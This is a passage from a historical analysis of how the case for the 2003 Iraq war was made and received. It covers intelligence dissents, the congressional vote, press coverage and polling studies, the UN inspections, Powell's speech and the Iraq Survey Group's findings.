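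The State Department's intelligence bureau came closest to the truth on the most important question, Iraq's nuclear programme. Its analysts believed that Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep the necessary skills and equipment. But they found no "compelling case" for a full programme and refused to guess when Iraq might have a bomb. They accepted the Energy Department's technical advice on the tubes and also noted that Iraq was ordering far more than seemed to make sense for centrifuges, had tested them in ways that suggested they were for rockets, and had taken little trouble to hide the purchase.

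The State Department's intelligence bureau had no secret source that the other agencies lacked. Its analysts wrote that Iraq "may be" pursuing a nuclear programme but that the evidence was "inadequate to support such a judgment". But no agency, including the bureau, recorded a dissent from the statement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, although the evidence for that was mostly old discrepancies in Iraq's weapons accounting, pictures of trucks and the word of a man whom the CIA had never questioned.

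## How Congress, the press and the public received the case for war

The public campaign for war began as a reply to critics, more than a month before the agencies finished their estimate. On 15 August 2002 Brent Scowcroft published "Don't Attack Saddam" in the *Wall Street Journal*. His main argument, quoted by Record, was that an invasion would "seriously jeopardize" the war on terrorism because other governments would cooperate less. Scowcroft was close to the president's father, and other senior Republicans were voicing doubts too. Dick Cheney answered on 26 August, telling a veterans' convention that "there is no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction".

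### From August to the Cincinnati speech

Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, set up the White House Iraq Group that month to coordinate what officials would say about Iraq. Karl Rove, Bush's chief political adviser, chaired it. Its members included communications advisers such as Karen Hughes and Mary Matalin, along with Condoleezza Rice, her deputy Stephen Hadley and Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, so some of the people who received the intelligence were also planning how to present it. Card told the *New York Times* in early September that the administration had waited until then to make its case because "from a marketing point of view, you don't introduce new products in August."

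At a meeting on 5 September, Michael Gerson, Bush's chief speechwriter, proposed a line about a "smoking gun" that might turn out to be a mushroom cloud. The journalists Michael Isikoff and David Corn write in *Hubris* (2006) that the group meant to save it for a presidential speech. Its members liked the line so much that one gave it to *Times* reporters preparing a story on Iraq's aluminium tubes.

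Any White House with a contested policy organises its publicity, so the group's existence does not show that its members disbelieved what they said. Freedman (2004), in *War in Iraq*, places the campaign in a long tradition of leaders overstating their case to get the public to accept sacrifices. He cites Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who is said to have advised President Truman in 1947 to "scare hell" out of Americans to win support for aid to Greece and Turkey.

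The tubes story led the *Times* on Sunday 8 September. Michael Gordon and Judith Miller, citing unnamed officials, reported that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of tubes that American experts believed were for enriching uranium. The article included the line about a mushroom cloud. On NBC that morning, Cheney mentioned the story and said it was "now public" that Saddam had been seeking tubes for a centrifuge. Rice told CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs" and also used the mushroom cloud line. Colin Powell and Donald Rumsfeld appeared on other channels the same day.

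The newspaper and the vice president were relying on the same classified analysis, though viewers could easily have taken them for separate sources. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts had rejected that analysis a year earlier, but their papers were also secret, so nobody outside the government could quote them in reply.

Bush spoke to the United Nations on 12 September and gave his fullest account of the threat in Cincinnati on 7 October, three days before the House of Representatives voted on the war resolution. He used the lack of final proof as a reason for haste, saying, "Facing clear evidence of peril, we cannot wait for the final proof," because that proof might be a mushroom cloud. He also said that approving the resolution did not make military action "imminent or unavoidable". The three big broadcast networks did not carry the speech live.

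### The vote in Congress

Bush sent Congress a draft resolution on 19 September. The House passed the final version on 10 October by 296 votes to 133, and the Senate passed it by 77 to 23 shortly after midnight. Elections for the whole House and a third of the Senate were less than four weeks away. Democrats held the Senate by a single seat, and many of them wanted to settle the Iraq question quickly so they could talk about the economy. Bush had already suggested how their opponents might use a delay against them, saying on 13 September that he did not know how a candidate could tell voters, "I think I'm going to wait for somebody else to act."

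Bush's father had waited until January 1991, after the midterm elections, to ask Congress to authorise the first war with Iraq. The Senate agreed by only 52 votes to 47. Most Democrats voted no, and some regretted it for years because the war was short and popular. Democrats who hoped to be president in 2004 remembered this, and John Kerry, John Edwards, Joseph Lieberman and Richard Gephardt all voted for war in 2002.

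Gephardt, who led the House Democrats, agreed the text of a resolution with Bush on 2 October. That undercut Senators Joseph Biden and Richard Lugar, who were working on a narrower resolution centred on disarmament. The agreed text let the president use force "as he determines to be necessary and appropriate" to defend against the threat from Iraq and enforce UN resolutions. It cited the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998, although Congress had stated in that Act that it did not authorise the use of American troops. Carl Levin proposed an alternative that would have authorised force only under a new UN resolution, with a further vote in Congress if the UN refused. The Senate rejected it by 75 to 24.

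Democrats were more divided than the final tallies show. House Democrats voted 126 to 81 against the resolution, while Senate Democrats voted 29 to 21 for it. Many who voted yes, including Kerry and Hillary Clinton, said they wanted to give Bush more leverage at the UN and were not voting for an immediate war. Bush's assurance in Cincinnati made that position easier to take.

Members had about nine days to read the classified estimate, which reached Congress on the night of 1 October and could be seen only in a secure room. In 2004 the *Washington Post* reported, citing aides who guarded the copies, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. More senators later told reporters they had read it, so the true number is uncertain, but it was clearly a minority. Clinton relied on briefings. In her speech before the vote, she said Saddam had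 given "aid, comfort, and sanctuary to terrorists, including Al Qaeda members", but added that there was apparently no evidence he had been involved in the September attacks.

Bob Graham, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, did read the estimate. He wrote in the *Washington Post* in 2005 that the dissents had struck him, and that it troubled him that so much of the information came from exiles and foreign services, with no American agent to verify it. When the public white paper appeared without those dissents, he began to question whether the White House was telling the truth. He voted no. Reading the estimate strengthened his opposition, but he had already concluded that a war with Iraq would distract from the fight against al-Qaeda. In the debate, he called the resolution too weak because it left out other terrorist groups.

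Other senators who read the estimate voted for the resolution. One was Dianne Feinstein, who had helped to request the estimate and has said that she read it. Jay Rockefeller, another member of the committee, also voted for the resolution and told the Senate there was "unmistakable evidence" that Saddam was working to develop nuclear weapons. A careful reader would have found dissents on the nuclear programme but none on chemical and biological weapons. The vote might have been closer if every member had read all 90 pages, but the resolution would probably still have passed.

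Before the vote, Graham's committee got George Tenet to declassify an important judgment by the intelligence agencies, that Saddam was unlikely to start an attack with such weapons unless he felt threatened. The judgment appeared in a letter from Tenet dated 7 October, the day Bush spoke in Cincinnati. Opponents quoted the letter in the debate, and Tenet responded with a statement that he saw no inconsistency between his agency's views and the president's.

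### What newspapers and networks reported

In May 2004 the editors of the *New York Times* published a note on the paper's coverage of Iraq's weapons. They had found articles that relied on Iraqi exiles bent on removing Saddam, and claims that nobody had challenged. They wrote that the story on Iraq's aluminum tubes should have been more cautious, since the hints of doubt came 1,700 words into a 3,600-word article. Five days after that story, the same reporters learned that intelligence agencies disagreed about the tubes. The paper reported this deep inside an article on page A13, under a headline that gave no sign of a correction. In January 2003 the IAEA challenged the theory that the tubes were meant for centrifuges, and the *Times* reported that on page A10.

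The editors said little about individual reporters and blamed colleagues at several levels who had been too eager for scoops. Their account of where stories ran in the paper is the most useful part, because it explains how a newspaper can print both sides and still mislead. Someone who read only the front page of the *Times* that autumn would have missed the dispute, which the paper covered on its inside pages.

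The *Washington Post* also usually ran articles that questioned the case for war on its inside pages. On 19 September 2002 Joby Warrick reported on page A18 that independent experts doubted the centrifuge theory. Two years later Howard Kurtz, the paper's media reporter, reviewed its coverage and counted more than 140 front-page articles that had focused heavily on the administration's case against Iraq.

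FAIR's *Iraq and the Media* (2015), a critical timeline from a media watchdog, disputes the claim that the press could hardly have done better. The reporting of Knight Ridder, a company that owned about thirty newspapers, is a good reason to doubt that claim. On 6 September, two days before the tubes story, its reporter Jonathan Landay wrote that officials with access to secret intelligence had seen no alarming increase in the threat from Iraq. In early October he described the agencies' split over the nuclear programme, and he and his colleagues Warren Strobel and John Walcott reported that officers, analysts and diplomats believed the administration's hawks were exaggerating.

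Landay and his colleagues talked mostly to lower-ranking officials who handled the intelligence and had no part in presenting it. Their documents were no better than those of the *Times*. But Knight Ridder owned no paper in Washington or New York, so few members of Congress or television producers saw the reporting, and some of the company's own papers did not print it. Other reporters could have found the same doubts before the vote, and some did, but the debate did not center on them.

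Susan Moeller found similar habits across the American press in *Media Coverage of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a University of Maryland study of coverage in May 1998, October 2002 and May 2003. She faulted journalists for treating nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a single threat, though they differ greatly in how many people they can kill and how hard they are to make. She also found that most reporters adopted the administration's description of the war on terror as a campaign against these weapons.

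*Whose Views Made the News?* (Hayes and Guardino, 2010) analysed all 1,434 evening news stories about Iraq on ABC, CBS and NBC from 1 August 2002 to 19 March 2003. It recorded whose words the networks used and whether those words favoured military action. Bush administration officials were the most frequently quoted sources, while opposition Democrats and anti-war groups were "barely audible". The overall tone of the coverage favoured war.

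But the networks did report opposition. An earlier version of the study covered 908 stories on ABC and CBS, according to Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008). The quotations in those stories were 34 per cent supportive, 35 per cent neutral and 30 per cent opposed. Nearly all the supportive quotations came from the administration and nearly all the opposed ones from foreigners, according to CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI*. The foreigners were mostly officials of Iraq and of countries such as France that wanted a diplomatic solution.

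It matters who voices an objection, since few Americans would trust Iraq's claims about its own weapons. But in a later article, Hayes and Guardino found that Democrats and independents who followed the news became more opposed to war as they heard more of this foreign criticism. Viewers rarely heard an American politician make the same case.

Political scientists use the term "indexing" for the habit behind these figures, in which reporters let the range of views among powerful officials set the range of views in the news. Indexing saves reporters from deciding who is right, and it works tolerably when the opposition party opposes, but in the autumn of 2002 the Democratic leaders mostly did not. Gershkoff and Kushner (2005), in *Shaping Public Opinion*, found the same pattern in print when they coded 35 front-page *Times* stories that followed Bush's speeches on Iraq. Thirty of the stories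 quoted a member of the administration, twelve quoted a Democrat and one quoted an ordinary American. The tone was neutral in 17 stories, favourable to Bush in nine and unfavourable in nine, so the imbalance lay mainly in who was quoted. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had told the paper that it would be "unfortunate" if people took his party's questions for opposition.

### What Americans believed before the campaign

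Polls from before August 2002 cast doubt on the idea that the campaign, passed on by a compliant press, persuaded Americans to support the war. In February 2001, before the attacks, 73 per cent of Americans told the pollster Opinion Dynamics that Saddam was likely to organise terrorism against American targets in revenge for recent air strikes. The same month, Gallup found 52 per cent in favour of sending ground troops to remove him. That rose to 74 per cent in November 2001 and fell to 53 per cent by August 2002. By Gallup's measure, the attacks moved opinion far more than the campaign ever did, and the campaign began as their effect was wearing off.

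Most Americans supported an invasion only with UN approval and allied support. *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War* (Kull, Ramsay and Lewis, 2003) cites a June 2002 poll by the Chicago Council on Foreign Relations in which 65 per cent held this view, 20 per cent would invade even if the United States had to go alone, and 13 per cent would not invade at all. In August, nearly everyone thought Iraq already had WMD (55 per cent) or was trying to develop them (39 per cent).

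The belief that Saddam had helped with the September attacks was old too. In *When Osama Became Saddam* (2004), Scott Althaus and Devon Largio collected every public poll question about his responsibility and found that the share of Americans willing to blame him was highest in the first days after the attacks and fell from then on. Many commentators blamed the administration for the belief when pollsters reported, around the first anniversary, that most Americans held it. Althaus and Largio also counted how often Bush and the news media mentioned him and bin Laden. Officials did begin to avoid bin Laden's name in the first half of 2002 while linking Saddam more often with terrorism, but the decline had already started.

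They also found that pollsters had exaggerated how many people believed Saddam was involved in the attacks. When the first surveys after the attacks asked an open question about who was responsible, people named bin Laden. Other questions in the same surveys asked only about Saddam and made people choose from set answers, and as many as eight in ten said he might have been involved. Pollsters then largely dropped the open question. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Polls, not Bush Administration, helped shape Americans' bias against Saddam* reports that only one later poll offered a range of answers, and about one in five people chose direct involvement.

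That poll came from the Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA), a research group at the University of Maryland where Kull and his colleagues worked. PIPA's results depended heavily on how it worded the question. When it asked in January 2003 whether Iraq had played an important role in the attacks, 68 per cent said it had. Both figures accurately report what people answered, but only the lower one measures belief in something like a joint plot.

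Althaus and Largio conclude that Bush "inherited and played into" a favourable climate of opinion, but they do not show that his speeches had no effect. Although public suspicion of Iraq was falling, it might have fallen faster if the president had not kept associating Iraq with the attacks.

### Did the speeches change minds?

Gershkoff and Kushner argue that the way Bush's speeches placed Iraq alongside terror and the September 2001 attacks "almost compelled listeners to infer a connection". They coded his speeches on terrorism or Iraq from 11 September 2001 to 1 May 2003. Of the 13 he gave after 11 September 2002, 12 mentioned terror and Iraq in the same paragraph, and ten of those did so in the same sentence. Seven mentioned the September attacks and Iraq in the same paragraph.

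They then compare the speeches with the polls. In the surveys they use, support for war never fell below 55 per cent from September 2002 onwards. They find this surprising, because on average 62 per cent of Americans expected the war to increase the short-term risk of terrorism at home, and 55 per cent expected it to be long. Nine per cent said the State of the Union address of January 2003 had converted them to supporting military action, and 10 per cent said the same of Powell's presentation to the UN a week later. Among people interviewed both before and after Powell spoke, the share who thought officials had given enough evidence of a link between Saddam and al-Qaeda rose from 38 to 68 per cent, with nearly all the increase among Democrats.

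That rise is the best evidence for their argument, because the pollsters asked the same people twice within a few days. It also suggests that Powell, whom Democrats trusted more than Bush, persuaded many people Bush had not. Their other evidence is weaker, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and a poll at the end of August put support above 55 per cent before the speeches they emphasise. Gershkoff and Kushner also write that support only began to grow once Bush had tied Iraq closely to terrorism, which does not fit Gallup's finding of 74 per cent support in November 2001.

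They also claim that terrorism, not WMD, was Bush's main theme. They count 35 references to terror or terrorism in the Cincinnati speech and only seven to WMD. But for WMD they counted only the phrases "weapons of mass destruction" and "weapons of mass murder", and Bush spent much of that speech discussing nuclear bombs, anthrax and nerve gas by name. They add that 82 per cent of Americans said they would support the war whether or not troops found WMD. Many who gave that answer may have been sure the weapons existed.

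Gershkoff and Kushner are more convincing when they address other explanations. They estimate that the rally effect, the usual rush of patriotic support as a war approaches, added about nine points, and only in March 2003. General trust in Bush cannot explain the rest, since by December 2002 fewer than half of Americans approved of his handling of the economy.

### The PIPA study of misperceptions

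Kull and his colleagues used seven polls from January to September 2003, with a total of 8,634 respondents. The polling firm Knowledge Networks recruited a national panel by random telephone calls and gave its members internet access, so the sample was not limited to people already online. In the last three polls, from June to September, the researchers asked about three claims that were plainly false by then: that the United States had found clear evidence of Saddam working closely with al-Qaeda, that it had found WMD in Iraq, and that most people in the world had favoured the war.

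In those months 48 per cent believed the first claim, 22 per cent the second and 25 per cent the third. Among the 1,362 people who were asked all three questions, 60 per cent believed at least one of the claims. Support for the war rose steeply with the number of false claims a person believed.

| False beliefs held | Share who thought the war was the best thing to do |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| One | 53% |
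| Two | 78% |
| All three | 86% |

Part of this pattern comes from party loyalty, because people who planned to vote for Bush were likelier both to hold the beliefs and to support his war. Kull and colleagues therefore ran a regression, a calculation that estimates the weight of each factor while holding the others constant. They reported the results as ratios of odds. From the table, the odds of support among people with all three beliefs, compared with people who had none, were

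(0.86 / 0.14) ÷ (0.23 / 0.77) ≈ 21.

Adjusting for voting intention, party, news habits, age, sex, income and education cut the ratio by about half, to 9.8, which was still large.

False beliefs also varied with where people got their news. Among those who relied mainly on Fox News, 80 per cent held at least one of the three, compared with 71 per cent for CBS, 47 per cent for newspapers and magazines, and 23 per cent for public broadcasting. Overall, people who paid more attention to the news were no less likely to be wrong. Among Fox viewers, 42 per cent of those who did not follow the news about Iraq at all believed that investigators had found clear evidence of the al-Qaeda link, and 80 per cent of those who followed it very closely did. Among people who relied on print, those who paid closer attention made fewer errors. The differences between networks remained when Kull and colleagues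 controlled for political views, though only 91 people named public broadcasting as their main source.

None of this shows that the false beliefs caused the support. Someone who already backed the war would tend to assume troops had found the weapons, and someone who liked Bush might choose Fox for that reason. Kull and colleagues accept this, and suggest the beliefs helped people settle doubts about a war fought without UN approval. They also asked their main questions after the invasion, so the answers cannot explain opinion before it.

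Their earlier polls come closer to doing that. In January 2003 they asked people whether they would agree with a decision to go to war if the UN Security Council refused its approval. Of those who believed they had seen conclusive evidence of Iraq's role in the September attacks, 56 per cent said yes. The figure was 42 per cent among those who believed in Iraq's role without having seen such evidence, and 9 per cent among those who did not believe in it. The first group made up only 13 per cent of respondents, but the second made up more than half. People who believed in Iraq's role were clearly more willing to go to war without UN approval, though here too it is uncertain whether the belief led to the willingness or the reverse.

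Most Americans still wanted UN approval shortly before the war. In a CBS poll on 4–5 March 2003, 59 per cent said the United States should wait for it. Once the war began, about 70 per cent called it the right decision, but between 15 and 22 points of that came from people who were unsure and said they supported Bush because he was president. PIPA had predicted this over the winter. When it described a president going to war without the UN, a third or more of respondents agreed with him, and about another quarter said they would support him even though they disagreed.

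### Why scrutiny was weak

Two political scientists have given competing explanations of why the case met so little resistance. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Kaufmann (2004) starts with the common belief that democracies avoid foolish wars because leaders must defend their evidence in open debate, where critics can expose bad arguments. He argues that this marketplace of ideas failed in 2002, even though enough information was available to show that many of the administration's claims were false or exaggerated.

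Kaufmann's reasons are mostly about control of information. The president controlled the intelligence agencies and could publish what helped him while keeping the rest secret. He also had more authority on foreign policy than any critic. The press, outside experts and the opposition party should have balanced this power but did not, and the shock of the attacks had made the public less sceptical. Kaufmann adds that Bush and his senior officials were set on regime change from early 2001. They were less united than that, but Kaufmann's argument about the 2002 debate does not depend on that claim.

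The tubes fit his account well. An official could leak the alarming side of a classified dispute, and people who knew the other side could not legally answer in public. The public white paper, with the State Department's dissent removed, also fits. Other evidence is harder for his account to explain. Landay's reporting, Warrick's article and Tenet's letter were all in print before the vote, and Feinstein and Rockefeller had access to the classified dissents. If missing information had been the main obstacle, what was available should have made more difference.

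Ronald Krebs challenged Kaufmann in an exchange of letters, *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann 2005), and developed his own explanation with Jennifer Lobasz in *Fixing the Meaning of 9/11* (2007). Krebs and Lobasz focus more on what politicians could say than on what people knew. In the weeks after the attacks, Bush described them as an assault by evil on American freedom and the start of a global war on terror. Leading Democrats accepted this description, and it became almost impossible for anyone seeking office to offer another, such as that the attacks were a reaction to American policy in the Middle East. Politicians of both parties had been calling Saddam evil for a decade. When Bush made confronting him part of the war on terror, Democrats who had endorsed that war had no reply that a wide audience would accept.

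Krebs and Lobasz call this rhetorical coercion. A speaker uses it to leave opponents without a usable answer, whether or not they are convinced. It would explain why the Democratic leaders argued mostly about procedure, such as allies, the UN and timing, and seldom disputed that Saddam was a pressing danger. It also explains why better information changed so little, since a senator who doubted the tubes still had to tell voters why he would leave a terrorist's likely ally in power.

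But opponents could answer, without disputing Bush's description of the attacks, that a war with Iraq would weaken the fight against al-Qaeda. Scowcroft made this argument in August. Al Gore, the Democratic candidate in 2000, said much the same in a speech on 23 September, and Graham also made the case. A politician could say this while sounding tougher on terrorism than the president. Most House Democrats found a way to defend a no vote. Krebs and Lobasz are mainly concerned with the party's national leaders, who did largely back the president. But those leaders also had the most to lose from a vote that might look weak in a presidential campaign.

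Fear of the voters explains their conduct more simply than either theory. The memory of 1991 made that fear reasonable, though it may have been exaggerated. Paul Wellstone of Minnesota was the only Democratic senator in a close race for re-election who voted no, and polls taken between the vote and his death in a plane crash on 25 October did not show him losing ground. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single race. Holding the vote after the election, as in 1991, would have removed the most immediate reason for silence and given members two more months to read the estimate. The October authorisation did not require Bush to come back to Congress before starting the war, so members who grew doubtful over the winter had no further vote on whether to begin it.

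## Inspections, invasion and the search for weapons, November 2002 to 2004

Four weeks after Congress authorised the war, the UN Security Council offered Iraq a way to avoid it. *Resolution 1441* (2002), adopted unanimously on 8 November, declared Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm and gave it "a final opportunity to comply". Iraq had 30 days to submit a full account of its weapons programmes, and inspectors were to start work within 45 days.

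The text was a compromise. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441*, France and Russia thought the first American and British draft made it too easy to start a war. The final version required any report of Iraqi violations to go back to the Council. It also opened Saddam Hussein's palaces to the inspectors, without the special conditions that had applied since 1998. But Council members did not settle whether an attack would need a second vote.

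### What the inspectors found

Inspections resumed on 27 November. By the end of February UNMOVIC, which handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, according to the United Nations (2003) record of the Council's meeting on 7 March. Inspectors had never visited 44 of those sites. They arrived without notice, nearly always got in promptly and saw no convincing sign that the Iraqis knew they were coming. The IAEA had made 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites.

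UNMOVIC's inspectors found little. On 16 January they found some empty 122 mm chemical munitions. They also began destroying about 50 litres of mustard agent that Iraq had declared. Their most important discovery was that a new missile, the Al Samoud 2, could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres. UNMOVIC ordered Iraq to destroy it, and by 7 March Iraq had broken up 34 of the missiles under supervision. Inspectors also followed up intelligence about mobile laboratories and underground weapons plants, using ground-penetrating radar to look for the plants, and found neither.

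Iraq still left a good deal unexplained. Its declaration of 7 December ran to about 12,000 pages but contained no new evidence on the questions open since 1998, such as how much anthrax and VX nerve agent Iraq had made and destroyed. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, pointed out that Iraq had been able to list the people who took part in the secret destruction of 1991, so it ought to have records of the quantities too. None of the first 28 scientists UNMOVIC asked would talk without an Iraqi official present, and by 7 March only ten of 38 had agreed to.

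UNMOVIC distinguished between Iraq's cooperation on "process", which was generally good, and on "substance", which was poor until late January and then improved. Blix told the Council that resolving the main questions would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

### Powell's speech of 5 February

Colin Powell's presentation to the UN Security Council began as a reply to the Iraqi declaration. The Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq* reports that the National Security Council asked the CIA in December to draft a public rebuttal, and that CIA officials learned only in late January that Powell would deliver it at the UN. Dick Cheney's office supplied a separate document of more than 40 pages, according to the same article. Powell and his aides spent several days at CIA headquarters arguing over drafts. *Truth and Consequences* (Auster, Mazzetti and Pound, 2003)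 reports that during a six-hour session on 1 February, Powell threw several pages in the air and refused to read them.

At the end of January the State Department's intelligence bureau objected to 38 claims in a draft of Powell's speech, and the drafters cut or changed 28 of them. They dropped a photograph of an Iraqi with marks on his arm, which was supposed to prove experiments on humans. They also dropped a claim that the aluminium tubes were too flimsy for rockets because one would bend if Powell rolled it under his hand. Energy Department engineers said this was wrong.

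Other claims stayed in the speech despite the bureau's objections. The Intercept's *Lie After Lie* (2018) compares the bureau's two memos with the speech. Powell told the Council that Iraqi agents were driving secret files around the countryside, and that a missile brigade had dispersed warheads filled with biological agents. The bureau had called both claims "highly questionable". He showed a satellite picture of a "decontamination vehicle" at a bunker, although the bureau had warned that it could be a water truck at an exercise with conventional explosives, as Iraq had told the inspectors. He admitted that experts disagreed about the tubes, but said their precision far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets. Two days earlier the bureau had told him that an American rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy and similar tolerances.

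Powell also altered a piece of evidence. He played a recording of two Iraqi officers discussing a coming inspection and read out a translation in which one told the other to "clean out all of the areas" and "make sure there is nothing there". In the State Department's own translation, the officer said only that he had sent a message "to inspect the scrap areas and the abandoned areas". American investigators later learned that Iraqi commanders had received orders on 25 January to certify that their units held no banned weapons. The conversation took place a few days later and is consistent with an army checking its own dumps.

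The Intercept concludes that Powell knowingly deceived the Council. The added words are hard to excuse, but the rest of the record is more mixed. Powell spent days throwing out weak material, which a man set on deception would have had no reason to do. His review left in the claim about mobile laboratories, which the State Department's analysts never challenged. That claim came mainly from Curveball, the Iraqi engineer in Germany whom the CIA had not yet questioned. Removing the worst claims may have made Powell more confident in those that remained, and he told the Council, "Every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources."

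The speech convinced many Americans, including Democrats who had doubted Bush. But Lauria (2020), a reporter who watched it from an interpreter's booth, recalls in *Iraq 20 Years* that every Council member except Britain and Spain remained highly sceptical of the argument for war.

### ElBaradei's report of 7 March

Mohamed ElBaradei, the director of the IAEA, told the Council in February that his inspectors had found no proof of illegal nuclear work, as UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* reported. On 7 March he addressed the American evidence item by item.

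ElBaradei began with the tubes. Iraq had handed over design documents, purchase records, minutes of committee meetings and samples, and the inspectors had interviewed the people involved. From these they worked out why Iraq wanted 81 mm tubes and why its engineers had kept changing the tolerances, the detail that had puzzled American analysts. The evidence pointed to an attempt to copy a rocket. ElBaradei concluded that the tubes were unlikely to have been related to centrifuges, and that Iraq very probably could not have redesigned them for that use.

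He then turned to magnets, which centrifuges need for their bearings. Iraq had put the magnets it bought into missile guidance systems, electricity meters and field telephones, and none of the magnets it had declared would work directly in a centrifuge. Iraq's factories had decayed over the previous four years, and many skilled workers had left.

He said the documents on uranium from Niger were "not authentic" and the allegations based on them were therefore unfounded. Within four days, CIA analysts wrote in a secret note, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), that they did "not dispute" the finding. They added that the United States had expressed concern about whether the papers were genuine when it gave them to the IAEA in February. Bush had given no such warning in his "sixteen words" in January.

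After three months ElBaradei had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He said the work would continue.

Powell replied at the same meeting that the IAEA had been days away from clearing Iraq in 1991 when it discovered a large nuclear programme, and that it should therefore be cautious now. He also said that a European country had supplied evidence that the tubes were too precise for unguided rockets. The warning about 1991 was serious, but the inspectors had become much harder to fool since then. Before the Gulf War, the agency had mostly checked the sites and materials that Iraq declared. Now its inspectors could go anywhere without notice, take samples of air and water, and draw on twelve years' knowledge of Iraq's scientists and factories.

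### Why nobody revised the estimate

ElBaradei's report should have troubled both sides of the old dispute among American analysts. It undercut the evidence from the tubes, on which the CIA relied, and the reports about magnets and uranium that had helped persuade the Energy Department. The remaining evidence was mainly Iraq's record, some purchases of machine tools, and reports that nuclear scientists were working together again. Yet the October estimate was still unchanged when the invasion began twelve days after the report.

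One reason was that the administration tended to treat a failed search as a sign that Iraq had hidden its weapons well. Powell told the Council that if Iraq really meant to disarm, he would not have to worry about searching for mobile laboratories and for underground facilities that he "knew existed". By that reasoning, only a confession could have counted in Iraq's favour, and Iraq had nothing left to confess. The White House had also lost patience with the inspectors. *Delegation Success and Policy Failure* (Tierney, 2008) cites a *New York Times* headline of 2 March that described Blix as "more a dead end than a guidepost" to the White House.

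Blix wanted months for inspections, but the United States could not easily keep such a large force waiting in the Gulf desert into the summer. Withdrawing it would have removed the pressure that, as even the Russian foreign minister acknowledged, had produced Iraq's cooperation. Syria's foreign minister, who opposed the war, complained that some people now treated the build-up itself as a reason for war, because the troops could not go back to barracks empty-handed.

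It was also no one's job to reconsider the whole estimate. Senators had requested it to help them decide how to vote, and they had already voted. The White House did not want another. CIA analysts corrected the record on the Niger papers in a separate note, but did not reconsider their main conclusion in light of the correction. In a new estimate, the agencies would have had to explain why they were changing their minds after the president and the secretary of state had repeated their findings to the world. The Iraq Inquiry in London similarly found that neither the British government's intelligence committee nor its policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had such weapons.

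France said it would block any resolution that led automatically to war. On 17 March the United States, Britain and Spain stopped seeking one, and Bush gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq. The inspectors left the next day.

### What the Iraq Survey Group found

American troops expected to find the weapons quickly. In April and May 2003 they captured two trailers that had almost certainly been used to make hydrogen for weather balloons. The CIA and the DIA identified the trailers, which were full of tanks and pipes, as mobile biological laboratories, and Bush told Polish television on 29 May, "We found the weapons of mass destruction."

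In June the search passed to the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of soldiers, intelligence officers and technical experts. David Kay, who had led nuclear inspections in Iraq in 1991, directed its work for the CIA. He had expected to find weapons, but in January 2004 he resigned and told the Senate, "we were all wrong". Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of UNSCOM, took over and published the final report that autumn. His team had searched the country, read captured files and questioned Saddam and his ministers.

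| Programme | When it ended, according to the group | What remained in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 1991 | Scientists and some hidden documents, but no organised effort to restart |
| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991 | A small number of old shells from before the Gulf War |
| Biological | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992, and gave up the programme after inspectors demolished its main plant in 1996 | Some expertise and equipment with civilian uses |
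| Missiles | Iraq gave up its long-range Scuds in the early 1990s | Active work on missiles that broke the 150-kilometre limit |

Duelfer concluded that Saddam still wanted to rebuild Iraq's capability to make weapons of mass destruction once sanctions had gone and the economy had recovered. Saddam planned to start with missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, and hoped to work gradually towards a nuclear capability. Iran worried Saddam most. Duelfer also judged that by the end of 1999 Iraq was close to escaping the sanctions in practice.

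Defenders of the war have relied on these passages. The evidence for them is weaker than for the findings about stocks, because the group found no written plan for a revival and relied on what Saddam's aides understood him to want. The passages also suggest that containment worked while it lasted. When Iraqi scientists proposed new weapons work around 2000, their superiors refused because it would violate UN resolutions, according to Braut-Hegghammer (2023), an Oxford lecture based on captured records and the private papers of Iraqi officials. Duelfer's findings gave a reason to worry about Iraq after sanctions, but they do not describe the threat that Bush and Powell had presented.

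### The cheater's dilemma

Saddam did not prove that Iraq had no weapons, even though doing so might have saved him. The Iraq Survey Group thought this was partly because he wanted Iran to believe he might still have them. UN inspectors had privately offered Washington and London a similar explanation as early as 1992.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, puts more weight on a problem that Iraq created for itself. A government that has hidden weapons stays under sanctions if it keeps denying everything. Admitting something new doesn't end the sanctions either, because it proves that the government lied before and leads the other side to ask what else it is hiding.

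In the spring of 1991, Iraq's weapons scientists advised their leaders to disclose everything, because programmes with thousands of employees were impossible to hide. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, overruled them and decided to declare only what foreigners already knew. Kamel may not have expected to need the deception for long. Saddam expected the inspectors to make a few visits and certify that Iraq was clean, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). After the inspectors caught Iraq hiding nuclear equipment, officials feared that revealing more weapons would bring an attack, so they chose to destroy the undeclared weapons in secret that summer.

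Records of a 1995 debate show how the trap worked. Inspectors had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, one of Saddam's most senior ministers, wanted to admit it and close the matter. Kamel replied that Iraq had hidden the biological weapons inside its chemical declarations, so admitting to them would reopen every file and the sanctions would never end. They settled on an implausible compromise and told the inspectors in July that Iraq had made large amounts of biological agent but never put it into weapons.

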